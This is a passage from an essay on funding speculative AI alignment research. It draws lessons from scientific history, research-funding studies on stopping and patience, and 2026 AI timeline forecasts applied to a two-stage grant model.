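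Wentworth's account of how people drift towards easier work is plausible, but it doesn't prove that too many have done so. A large programme can still be the best place for the next researcher if the work there is far from finished. In the example with 100 researchers, the leading programme is clearly overcrowded, because its last ten people add only about one percentage point to its chance of success. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for experimental alignment. The argument that an area is overcrowded is strongest for work that AI companies would fund anyway to make their products more reliable, since extra charitable funding may change very little there.

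### When neglect is a warning

A programme may have few researchers because capable people studied it and decided that it wouldn't work. In that case their absence is evidence against it.

Suppose a funder gives a programme a 10 per cent chance of being promising. A capable researcher who studies it closely would join with probability 0.3 if it is promising and 0.1 if it isn't. If five such people study it independently and all decline, the chance that it is promising falls to about 3 per cent. If only the first studied it and the other four copied that decision, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. If nobody has studied it, the lack of researchers is no evidence, and the chance is still 10 per cent.

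A funder should find out who has looked at a neglected programme and why they stayed away. Low pay, few jobs, unfamiliar mathematics and difficulty publishing can all keep researchers away, but have little to do with whether the idea is right. Singular learning theory, for example, was unfamiliar to most alignment researchers before 2023. Agent foundations is more worrying because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave it up after long experience, though mainly for lack of time.

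A funder can also test why a programme is small by offering money. The corrigibility fund had far more applicants than grants, so that subject was not small for lack of willing people. If capable people study a programme and still decline good salaries and several years of security to work on it, the funder should take their refusal seriously.

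## How did once-marginal scientific programmes become central?

Advocates of speculative research often point to ideas that most experts dismissed and that turned out to be right. Four of the best-known examples are neural networks, messenger RNA vaccines, continental drift and the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers. These examples can't show how often marginal programmes succeed, because people remember them for having succeeded. Four successes would be a rate of 4 per cent among 100 equally marginal programmes but 0.04 per cent among 10,000, and we can't tell from the successes alone how many programmes there were. The histories do show how these programmes survived and what changed the experts' minds.

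### Neural networks

The best-known neural network of the 1960s was the perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about its limits. For example, a simple perceptron can't detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. To do so, it would have to stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold couldn't be below zero. It would also have to switch on for either input alone, so each weight would have to exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together would also exceed it, and the perceptron would wrongly switch on when both inputs are on.

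An extra layer of units solves the problem, but researchers had no good way to train one. According to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM, neural networks were in disrepute when Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972. Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy, thinks the mathematics doesn't fully explain this disrepute. He argues that people came to see the whole approach as refuted because a rival approach, based on symbols and rules, was becoming established and had its own system for allocating money and authority.

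Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, when backpropagation gave researchers a way to train the middle layers. By the mid-1990s they were out of favour again. Companies had promised investors too much, and other methods were doing well.

Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a small programme on neural computation. The official who recommended it was a physician. When about 15 of the researchers came to make their case, he noticed that the others went quiet and listened whenever Hinton spoke.

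*Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality*, a 2014 Wired profile, puts CIFAR's spending at half a million dollars a year. Other figures range from the $400,000 reported by VentureBeat to about $10 million over ten years. Even the highest figure is small, but it excludes most of the cost, because the members already had university jobs. The programme brought them together for regular workshops. In 2005 it started a summer school, which had 28 participants in its first year (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

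In 2006 Hinton and colleagues found an efficient way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and CIFAR renewed the programme two years later. In 2009 two graduate students used graphics processors to train a network that slightly outperformed the best existing system on a standard speech test. The decisive result came in 2012, when a network from Toronto almost halved the previous error rate in a public contest to recognise objects in photographs. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the network's error rate as 16.4 per cent, by the contest's measure of five guesses per image. Most researchers in computer vision soon abandoned their own methods.

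*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition as basically the kind Yann LeCun had been developing for many years. The main differences were that it was trained on more than a million labelled images and ran on much faster processors. More money in the 1990s could have paid for more computing, but not for the chips of 2012. A funder could still have seen that the idea had promise, because two groups had already used special hardware to show that neural networks could compete with the best speech systems if they had enough processing power.

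Members of CIFAR's programme told Wired that deep learning was inevitable but arrived sooner because of their work. This is plausible, although they were judging their own influence.

### Messenger RNA

Messenger RNA carries the instructions that a cell follows to make a protein. Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to inject it into patients so that their cells would make proteins they needed. She first applied for a grant to do this in 1990. By then researchers knew that the main obstacle was the immune system, which destroyed injected RNA before it could reach the cells (*Pioneers in Science*, Advanced Science News).

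According to WIRED's *How mRNA went from a scientific backwater to a pandemic crusher*, funders rejected many of Katalin Karikó's applications, and an attempt to raise venture capital also failed. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania told her to give up the research or accept a demotion and a pay cut. She took the demotion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) later reported that one official had said she was "not of faculty quality".

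The evidence for Karikó's work was poor in 1995, though the university's decision looks foolish now. According to Fortune (2023), her cells kept dying after she injected them with RNA, and she couldn't work out why. A funder with a sensible stopping rule might have stopped too. Karikó later won a Nobel Prize, but many other researchers must have had failed experiments and rejected applications in 1995, and most of them did not.

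Karikó kept the programme going on a reduced salary and, after meeting the immunologist Drew Weissman in 1997, worked on it with him. In a series of papers beginning in 2005, they showed that certain changes to nucleosides, the building blocks of RNA, prevent the immune reaction.

That result did not bring them money. They founded a company a year later, but it never obtained the patent because of a dispute with the university. According to PharmaVoice, the rights went to another company and eventually reached BioNTech and Moderna, while the researchers' grants ran out. BioNTech hired Karikó in 2013. BioNTech and Moderna both had vaccines in use within a year of the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

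Earlier funding might have helped RNA research more than it would have helped neural networks. Researchers had a well-defined problem, which was to find the part of the RNA that set off the immune system. They solved it through laboratory work with a specialist in a neighbouring field, and a funder could have paid for such a collaboration in 1990.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and later moved apart. He pointed out that South America fits against Africa and that some rock formations continue from one to the other. The same fossils appear on continents thousands of miles apart, and glaciers have left traces in places that are now hot. Wegener also made mistakes, such as estimating that Greenland was moving away from Europe at ten metres a year, more than a hundred times too fast.

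The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, disputes the common textbook claim that geologists rejected drift because Wegener had no mechanism for it, and calls it false. In 1928 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and that these carry the continents along. Geologists widely read and cited his idea, which is close to the modern explanation, but most American geologists still rejected drift.

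Oreskes traces American geologists' hostility to drift partly to their belief that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the evidence. Wegener seemed to have started with his answer. Drift also conflicted with their model of how the crust floats, which had predicted measurements across the United States very precisely. In 1933 two of them explained the matching fossils by proposing narrow land bridges that had since sunk. There was no other evidence for the bridges, but the idea ended the American debate for two decades.

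A few geologists, mostly in Europe and its former colonies, continued to work on drift. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026) observes that drift's biggest supporters tended to be the rare scientists who had worked on more than one continent. Alexander du Toit, for example, travelled from South Africa to South America to compare the rocks, and published the results in 1927. A funder could have paid for some sceptical Americans to make the same trip, as a cheap way to find out how much of their doubt came from having seen only American rocks.

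The evidence that settled the dispute came from surveys funded by the US Navy, which had no interest in the dispute itself. The Navy wanted magnetic maps of the sea floor to help submarines navigate, and in the 1950s it provided nearly 90 per cent of the money for academic oceanography. The surveys found long stripes of rock magnetised alternately in opposite directions.

Drift could explain the stripes. If the sea floor is splitting along a ridge, molten rock rises into the gap and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. The field reverses every few hundred thousand years. Suppose that the rock moves away from the ridge at 2 centimetres a year and the field reverses after 500,000 years. The stripe will then be

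0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000 metres

wide, with a matching stripe on the other side of the ridge. No theory of fixed continents and sunken land bridges predicts this.

In 1963, Lawrence Morley proposed that magnetic stripes on the seafloor record its spreading, but journals rejected his paper. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published the same idea that year, and by 1966 the Navy's data had confirmed it. Almost all geologists accepted plate tectonics by about 1970, although Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* notes that some prominent Americans held out for years.

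Extra money for Wegener's followers in the 1930s would mostly have paid for more fossils and rock comparisons, which their opponents had already learned to explain away. Researchers did not develop instruments sensitive enough to measure the weak magnetism of ancient rocks until the 1950s.

### Stomach ulcers

In the early 1980s most doctors thought stomach acid caused ulcers, and they argued about which drugs or operations reduced it best. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, doctors who met at the Royal Perth Hospital in 1981, suspected a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

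The experiment made him famous, but it involved one person, who did not get an ulcer. A much better test was to give ulcer patients antibiotics in clinical trials and see whether their ulcers came back.

The medical establishment was sceptical, so Marshall looked for money elsewhere, according to Research Professional News. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble paid for a fellowship in the United States and arranged support for a laboratory at the University of Virginia. He worked there for ten years and developed cheap, reliable tests for the infection, according to Newsbytes' *The Nobel-winning scientist who made himself sick*. In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antimicrobial drugs for ulcer patients who had the infection.

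This programme would have been the easiest of the four for a funder to judge. By 1984 Marshall and Warren had a specific claim, a bacterium that doctors could look for, and drugs that might kill it. Nobody had to wait for a new instrument, so funding large trials earlier would probably have changed treatment sooner.

### Two well-supported programmes that failed

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, had most of what the four programmes lacked. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted a new kind of computer that would reason with logic, using many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That is about $38 million a year, roughly 75 times Wired's figure for CIFAR's later programme.

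The engineers built the machines. One had 512 processors, and the IPSJ Computer Museum describes it as the world's fastest and largest computer for its purpose. But Shapiro (1992) recalled that the project aimed to build systems suited to the major computer applications of the next decade, and it did not achieve this. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics had called it reckless at the start and now complained that it had missed its grand goals.

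Before it began, Japan's Fifth Generation Project looked safer than any of the four successes. Leading Japanese experts had gathered advice from around the world and agreed on a plan. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, still considered that plan the most valuable part, even though the project was supposed to produce computers. A careful funder might have worried that success depended on what customers would want ten years later and how much ordinary computers would improve by then, neither of which an early experiment could settle.

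Cold fusion looked different. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a table-top device, which would have meant cheap and abundant energy. Within weeks the university's president suggested that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million institute, as Physics Today reported that December.

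Physicists could easily check for fusion by counting neutrons. In ordinary fusion between nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, about half of the reactions release a neutron. One watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion reactions a second, so the device should have released nearly a trillion neutrons a second. That would kill anyone who stood beside it for an hour. Sandia National Laboratories ran similar devices for up to 45 days and found no neutrons and no extra heat.

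In July a panel of 22 scientists told the US government that the evidence for cold fusion was not persuasive and did not justify special research centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*. Utah opened its institute in August anyway, with $4.5 million, and closed it in June 1991. The government reviewed the claims again in 2004 and found them no more convincing, Physics Today (2005) reported.

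In its first weeks, cold fusion had a lot in common with Marshall's theory. Its advocates were challenging specialists in another field, most of whom doubted them, and a cheap experiment could show who was right. A funder in April 1989 had good reason to pay for a few months of replication, because even a tiny chance of abundant energy justified the expense. Utah's mistake was to fund further work after the early results had turned out badly.

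The rush to announce cold fusion was a warning sign before the tests. Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024) recounts that Pons and Fleischmann had agreed to submit their paper on the same day as a rival physicist but sent it early, and that the university held its press conference before publication to protect its patent claims. Karikó and Weissman patented their work too, so wanting a patent is not suspicious in itself, but they also published it in a form that other laboratories could check and use.

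### How the alignment programmes compare

All four successes eventually produced a result that outsiders could recognise. A computer scientist who disliked neural networks could read the contest scores, and a doctor who believed that acid caused ulcers could see whether patients stayed well after antibiotics.

Singular learning theory comes closest to this among the three alignment programmes, because researchers can retrain a model and measure what changed. It is perhaps where neural networks were in 2009, with a respectable result on a standard test but no dramatic win. But it is no longer short of money. The $160 million grant to Resolution also covers other research, but it is 16 times the highest estimate of what CIFAR's programme cost over ten years.

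The controller experiment that ARIA cancelled could have won over sceptics of provable safety. ARIA's programme, like the Fifth Generation project, had government money and an ambitious plan based on formal logic, but ARIA changed course after less than two years, unlike the Japanese ministry. Provable safety has also benefited from outside technology, as neural networks did from graphics processors, because AI systems have made proofs easier to write.

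The Alignment Research Center has a clear test, which is to match random sampling on a trained network, but most of the rest of agent foundations has none. The lack of a test isn't conclusive evidence against a programme, because nobody in 1930 could have named magnetic stripes on the sea floor as the test of continental drift. But Wegener made a claim about the physical world that some instrument might one day check, whereas much of agent foundations is a search for the right definitions. None of the four successes was a search of that kind, so they provide little evidence for or against it.

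The sums that kept the four programmes alive can also understate how much an alignment programme needs. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.7 million for agent foundations researchers, more than three times Wired's annual figure for CIFAR, before allowing for inflation. But Hinton, Marshall and even Karikó had salaries from universities or hospitals. Many alignment theorists work outside universities, so a grant often has to cover their living costs as well as their research, and the same sum supports fewer people.

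The largest difference is time. These are rough dates for when each idea first met serious resistance and when most experts accepted it. For messenger RNA, the second date is when the vaccines came into use.

| Programme | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | 1912 | 1968 | 56 |
| Neural networks | 1969 | 2012 | 43 |
| Messenger RNA | 1990 | 2020 | 30 |
| Bacterial cause of ulcers | 1981 | 1994 | 13 |

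None of the four programmes would have met a ten-year deadline set at the start, but they didn't need to. Wegener's theory was as useful to geologists in 1968 as it would have been in 1930, whereas an alignment theory may be useless if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

A funder doesn't have to join at the start, though. CIFAR began its programme 35 years after Minsky and Papert's book and saw the decisive result within eight years. It joined when the main ideas already existed and computers were becoming fast enough to test them. A funder with little time should look for alignment programmes in a similar position, where existing work could be tested once someone builds one missing tool or solves one well-defined problem.

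Of the four programmes, messenger RNA came closest to having a deadline, although nobody knew the date in advance. Karikó and Weissman published their main discovery 15 years before the pandemic. If they had made it in 2021, it would have come too late for the first Covid vaccines, however much governments were by then willing to spend.

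## How often does risky research pay off, and do funders stop in time?

The histories of neural networks and continental drift leave out the ideas that stayed neglected. Databases of scientific papers include many such ideas, so they are better evidence of how often recognition comes late and which kinds of funding tend to precede success.

### Late recognition

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that almost nobody cites for years and that then becomes popular. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22,379,244 papers in the natural and social sciences. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For every year in between, they measured how far the paper's citations fell below the line and divided the gap by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were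 none. They added up the results to get the paper's score.

Suppose that nobody cites a paper for 20 years and that it then gets ten citations in its best year. The line rises by half a citation a year, so the score is

0.5 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 95

This is well above the threshold for the top 1 per cent, which is about 33. The top 1,000 papers all scored at least 318. One of them, a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, saw its citations rise sharply in 2002. The scores rise smoothly from ordinary papers to extreme ones, and Ke and colleagues conclude that late recognition is not exceptional.

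This should give a funder only limited comfort. The top 1,000 are about one paper in 22,000, and that count excludes another 12.8 million papers in the database that had never been cited. A paper can also score low either because people recognised it at once or because they never did, so the scores can't be used to estimate a neglected paper's chance of success. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) summarises earlier work that estimated this chance directly. It falls steeply over the years for papers that almost nobody cites, but depends less on the length of the wait for papers with a few regular readers.

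Sleeping beauties, papers that are widely cited only after years of neglect, usually get noticed by researchers in other fields. About 80 per cent of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field. Singular learning theory, for example, came to alignment from statistics. To judge whether a neglected theory is useful, a funder should therefore ask people in neighbouring fields as well as the theory's own specialists.

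### Novel papers and patient grants

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if it combined earlier knowledge in a way that no article had before. Novel articles were more likely than others both to fail and to end up among the most cited. In the first few years, however, they were less likely to be among the most cited, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A funder who judges grants by early citations or famous journals will therefore undervalue novel work.

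In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether patient funders get better results by comparing two ways of funding biology research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction freely and expects some early failures. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, funds specific projects, typically for three to five years, and is much less forgiving at renewal.

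The study followed 73 scientists whom the Hughes institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still needed ordinary public grants. After adjusting for differences in earlier achievements, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1 per cent. The Hughes scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before.

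The two groups' results were about the same for the first three years and differed only after four or five, so anyone who evaluated the Hughes programme after three years would have found no benefit.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from patience. The Hughes institute chose its scientists carefully, and it may have noticed promise that the study didn't adjust for. It also gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with public grants. But the Hughes scientists moved into newer topics and changed direction more, as one would expect if the freedom made a difference.

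The Hughes institute ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 per cent of the remaining ones at the second, so about 39 per cent of scientists had lost their appointment after two reviews. Recent achievements had little effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second.

### What reviewers can predict

Reviewers have some ability to pick good projects. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) cites a study by Li and Agha (2015) of grants from the National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, those with a review score one standard deviation worse produced 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers, after allowing for the scientist's record and institution. The study doesn't show what the rejected projects would have achieved.

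Reviewers also have biases. In a randomised study by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), which the same report describes, experts gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The second result suggests that the few specialists available to review alignment proposals may be too harsh on their colleagues, though the usual worry is that they will be too kind. A funder can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

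A lottery among all proposals that pass a basic check would remove the bias against novelty, but it would also discard the useful information in the scores. At ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk technology, programme directors read the reviews but choose projects using their own judgement. About half of the projects they chose would not have been funded if the agency had simply picked the highest scores. When two proposals had the same average score, directors were more likely to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about. Goldstein and Kearney, in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, treat this discretion as a possible remedy for the bias against new ideas. The projects with lower scores showed no sign of doing worse, but too few had finished for a proper test.

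### Do funders stop?

Staged funding works only if the funder stops funding programmes when the evidence is bad. In the earlier two-stage example, a funder with a perfect signal gained $3 million per programme on average. If that funder keeps funding 12 per cent of the programmes it knows to be poor, the gain disappears.

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, studied venture capital investments in the United States between 1989 and 2004. The more rounds of funding a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end an investment, although the expected returns were falling. This happened despite the firms' experience, competitors and strong interest in profit, which should make them good at stopping. Guler points to politics inside the firms, and to pressure from co-investors and from the people whose money the firms manage.

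Giving in to that pressure can be rational for the firm. A research summary from HKUST (2017), a university in Hong Kong, describes evidence that a venture capital firm that abandons its co-investors later finds it harder to work with those co-investors' other partners. Rita McGrath, who had defended staged investment against Adner and Levinthal, found Guler's results "sobering". She had recommended ruthlessly shutting down projects that miss their goals, and she suspected that ordinary companies would be far worse at this than professional investors.

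*Stage-Gate Escalation* shows how this happened at the phone maker Sony Ericsson, which reviewed its projects at a series of checkpoints. At the early checkpoints, people knew too little to prove that a project would fail. Later they could have found out, but they were concentrating on finishing the project and didn't update their forecasts. When someone did lower a forecast, senior managers paid more attention to the project, which seems to have made them less likely to end it. Data from a second company showed the same pattern.

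ARPA-E has more power to stop projects than most public funders. By law, its directors must recommend ending projects that fall short, and they rate every project each quarter as green, yellow or red. A red rating means the project has missed a major milestone and may not recover. ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 projects early. About 39 per cent of projects had at least one red quarter, and 22 of the 25 that ended early were rated red when they ended. If these figures describe the same set of projects, ARPA-E stopped only about one in eight of those that were ever rated red.

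That may have been reasonable, because a project that continued after a red quarter had a 34 per cent chance of a better rating the next quarter. But directors added or removed milestones in at least 45 per cent of projects, so some ratings may have improved because the target became easier. The National Academies' data don't show which improvements were real recoveries.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E's staff changed projects often and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. It suggests that this lets the agency take bigger risks at the start. But *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that ARPA-E expanded budgets and timelines more often than it cut them, with the average project gaining $200,000 and half a year. Although ARPA-E watches its projects closely, it mostly adjusts them instead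 of ending them.

### What makes stopping easier

One remedy is to write down a test for stopping before the work begins. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to drop a failing new product. Most were strongly inclined to continue. Neither giving them better information nor asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch made much difference. Committing them at launch to a ready-made rule worked better, as did bringing in a new person to make the decision. The new person was slightly more effective, but neither method completely removed the bias towards continuing.

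A test that researchers and their grant manager write for themselves may therefore achieve very little. Someone with no stake in the grant should write it, or at least approve it, before the first payment. It should also be specific enough that nobody can argue about the result. For the Alignment Research Center, it could name a trained network, an amount of computing, an error to beat and a date.

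The person who decides whether a project continues should also be an outsider, not just someone new to the job. ARPA-E's directors serve three-year terms, and 70 per cent of projects changed director at least once. Those projects were no more likely to end early than the others. Only 25 projects ended early, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. But a new director still works for the same agency and has to get along with the same people. The Hughes institute has candidates reviewed by a panel of eminent scientists from outside its own programme, and asks each candidate for only five papers, so that a long list of minor results doesn't help.

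Adding more people to the decision does not necessarily improve it. Guler warns that safeguards against one person's bias can create new political pressures. If several foundations support the same programme, each may hesitate to be the first to leave. They could agree at the start that one outsider will judge whether the programme has passed the test, and that each foundation will then decide for itself whether to continue funding.

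Stopping a programme is also easier when it doesn't ruin the researchers. The Hughes institute keeps paying scientists for two years after it ends an appointment, so they can look for other funding without closing their laboratories. Suppose the funder in the two-stage example gives $300,000 to each programme it stops. Because it stops most programmes, this costs an average of about $270,000 per programme started. The payment is worthwhile if it lowers the share of poor programmes that wrongly continue by just over one percentage point, which seems likely if it makes researchers less desperate to defend their projects.

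Stopping before anyone depends on the money is cheaper still, as when ARIA cancelled its competition before choosing a winner.

### Would strict milestones have killed the successes?

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the National Institutes of Health for a grant to fund three projects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso recount that the reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The agency gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and within four years he had strong evidence that it could work. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

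Quarterly milestones for the two approved projects would have stopped Capecchi. But he did face a deadline, and he believed he would have lost his funding if he had missed it. He could choose his own route but had to show a convincing result at the end, which is a good model for a speculative grant.

The threat of being stopped can also change what people attempt. *Motivating Innovation* (Klingebiel, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who doubted their own ability, and so expected their project to be cut, often avoided innovating. Confident people were more willing to try. A harsh stopping rule may therefore select for confident people, who are not necessarily right.

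Gustavo Manso's theory, which the Hughes study was designed to test, is that to encourage exploration, a funder should sometimes promise not to stop after early failure, even if stopping would look sensible at the time. This conflicts with option reasoning, in which all the value of the early stage comes from being able to stop after it.

The conflict mostly disappears if the promise covers only the cheap early stage. The funder guarantees a few years of salary without quarterly targets, then applies a strict test before paying for the expensive follow-up. It can't save money by ending the small grant early, but it can still refuse to make the large one. The Hughes institute does something similar with its lenient first review and stricter second one.

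No rule of this kind would have saved every eventual success. A guaranteed five-year grant to Katalin Karikó in 1990 would have ended ten years before her main discovery.

How strict the test for continuing a programme should be depends on how much success is worth. In the two-stage example, success is worth $200 million, and wrongly continuing an extra 1 per cent of poor programmes costs five times as much as wrongly stopping an extra 1 per cent of promising ones. The two errors cost the same if success is worth about $610 million, and at $2 billion wrongly stopping promising programmes costs more than eight times as much as wrongly continuing poor ones. People who expect enormous benefits from alignment theory therefore have a good reason to prefer lenient tests, but they should be wary of it because it would justify continuing almost any programme whatever its results.

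### From biology and energy to alignment theory

None of these studies gives a success rate for speculative research programmes. They count papers, scientists and projects, and most of them measure success by citations. A theory can be cited often without making any AI system safer, and much agent foundations research is published on internet forums that citation databases don't cover.

The Hughes results are hard to apply directly to alignment research because the institute chose people who had already succeeded. It looked for scientists with an independent, high-impact paper, and their universities had to nominate them. Few alignment theorists have a record that outsiders can judge as easily. Biology also has many eminent scientists who can review a candidate they haven't worked with.

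ARPA-E's methods need measurable goals. For example, one programme required a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour for storing electricity. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the approach is poorly suited to basic research. They doubt it would work even for a large American project to understand the human brain, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand it. Progress towards a definition of agency is just as hard to measure.

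ARPA-E is therefore a reasonable model for verified software and for singular learning theory's retraining experiments, because a team's results can be checked against a numerical target. It could also suit the Alignment Research Center's attempts to beat sampling. For the rest of agent foundations, a funder would do better to copy the Hughes institute by choosing a few people, leaving them alone for a fixed term, then asking mathematicians and computer scientists from outside the field to judge their best three or four results. If the outsiders can't see why those results matter, that is a reason not to fund the follow-up, but it doesn't prove the ideas are wrong.

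The evidence that funders find it hard to stop is the easiest to apply to alignment research, because it comes from settings as different as venture capital, mobile phones and experiments with executives. Foundations could show how often this happens by publishing how many speculative grants reached their test date, how many passed, and how many continued without passing.

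## How do short AI timelines change the value?

If developers build very powerful AI systems in five years and lose control of them, an alignment theory that takes fifteen years would come too late to help. Accounting for this deadline means multiplying the benefit of research by the chance that it arrives in time. If the deadline has a 10 per cent chance of falling each year, a result that takes five years has a 59 per cent chance of being in time, and one that takes fifteen years has a 21 per cent chance. Ordinary discounting doesn't capture this risk. At 5 per cent a year, it only reduces a $200 million benefit in fifteen years to about $96 million today.

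### A deadline in the two-stage example

In the two-stage example, a funder with a perfect signal gains $3 million per programme on average. Let L be the chance that a successful result comes too late. The follow-up for a promising programme is then worth, in millions,

0.4 × 200 × (1 − L) − 30 = 50 − 80L

One programme in ten is promising, and the early stage costs 2, so the expected gain is

0.1 × (50 − 80L) − 2 = 3 − 8L

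The gain falls to zero when L is 37.5 per cent. Above that, the funder shouldn't start.

The follow-up alone remains worth funding until L reaches 62.5 per cent, so here too a funder may be right to finish a programme it would not start today.

The funder may also learn more about the deadline during the early stage. If it knew for certain, before paying for the follow-up, whether the result would be in time, the expected gain would be 3 − 5L, where L is the chance that the result is late. The early stage would then be worth funding until L reached 60 per cent. Real funders will learn something between nothing and certainty. A higher value for success would also justify funding the early stage at a higher L. If success were worth $2 billion, the early stage would be worth funding even with a 93 per cent chance of being late.

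### The forecasts in late 2026

The most alarming recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

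Five days later, on 10 November, forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their predicted dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

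These forecasts change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still put only a 50 per cent chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were reacting too strongly. In his reply to the forecast, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied progress in AI research, which doesn't show that AI will soon master fields where data are harder to collect. He also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He distrusts staff polls in which the reported speed-up reached twelvefold. By his calculation,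 even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has long written about existential risk, thinks planners should not choose between short and long timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He also reported that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

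This table applies several forecasts to the two-stage example, treating the arrival of such AI as the deadline. Kokotajlo's March figures come from Ord and refer to AI at least as good as top experts at almost everything.

| Forecast | Results ready by | Chance of being too late | Expected gain, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 2031 | 20% | 1.4 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 2038 | 50% | −1.0 |
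| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | January 2029 | 28% | 0.8 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | January 2033 | 63% | −2.0 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 | 35–65% | 0.2 to −2.0 |

The loss never exceeds 2, because a funder who expects the result to be late can refuse the follow-up.

On Ord's figures, a programme that takes about nine years can still be worth starting. On the November figures, a programme that needs one more year is already close to break-even. A funder who gives both forecasts equal weight would put the chance of missing a 2031 deadline at 35 per cent or more, even if the chance in the November forecast stopped rising after 2027. That is also close to break-even, so whether the grant is worth making can depend on which forecast the funder uses.

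The deadline for a useful result may fall before or after any of these milestones. Developers need time to test a theory and build it into their training methods, so a result may have to arrive well before the AI does. But the first systems of this kind may stay under control for a while, which would leave time to use a late result.

### Insuring against an early deadline

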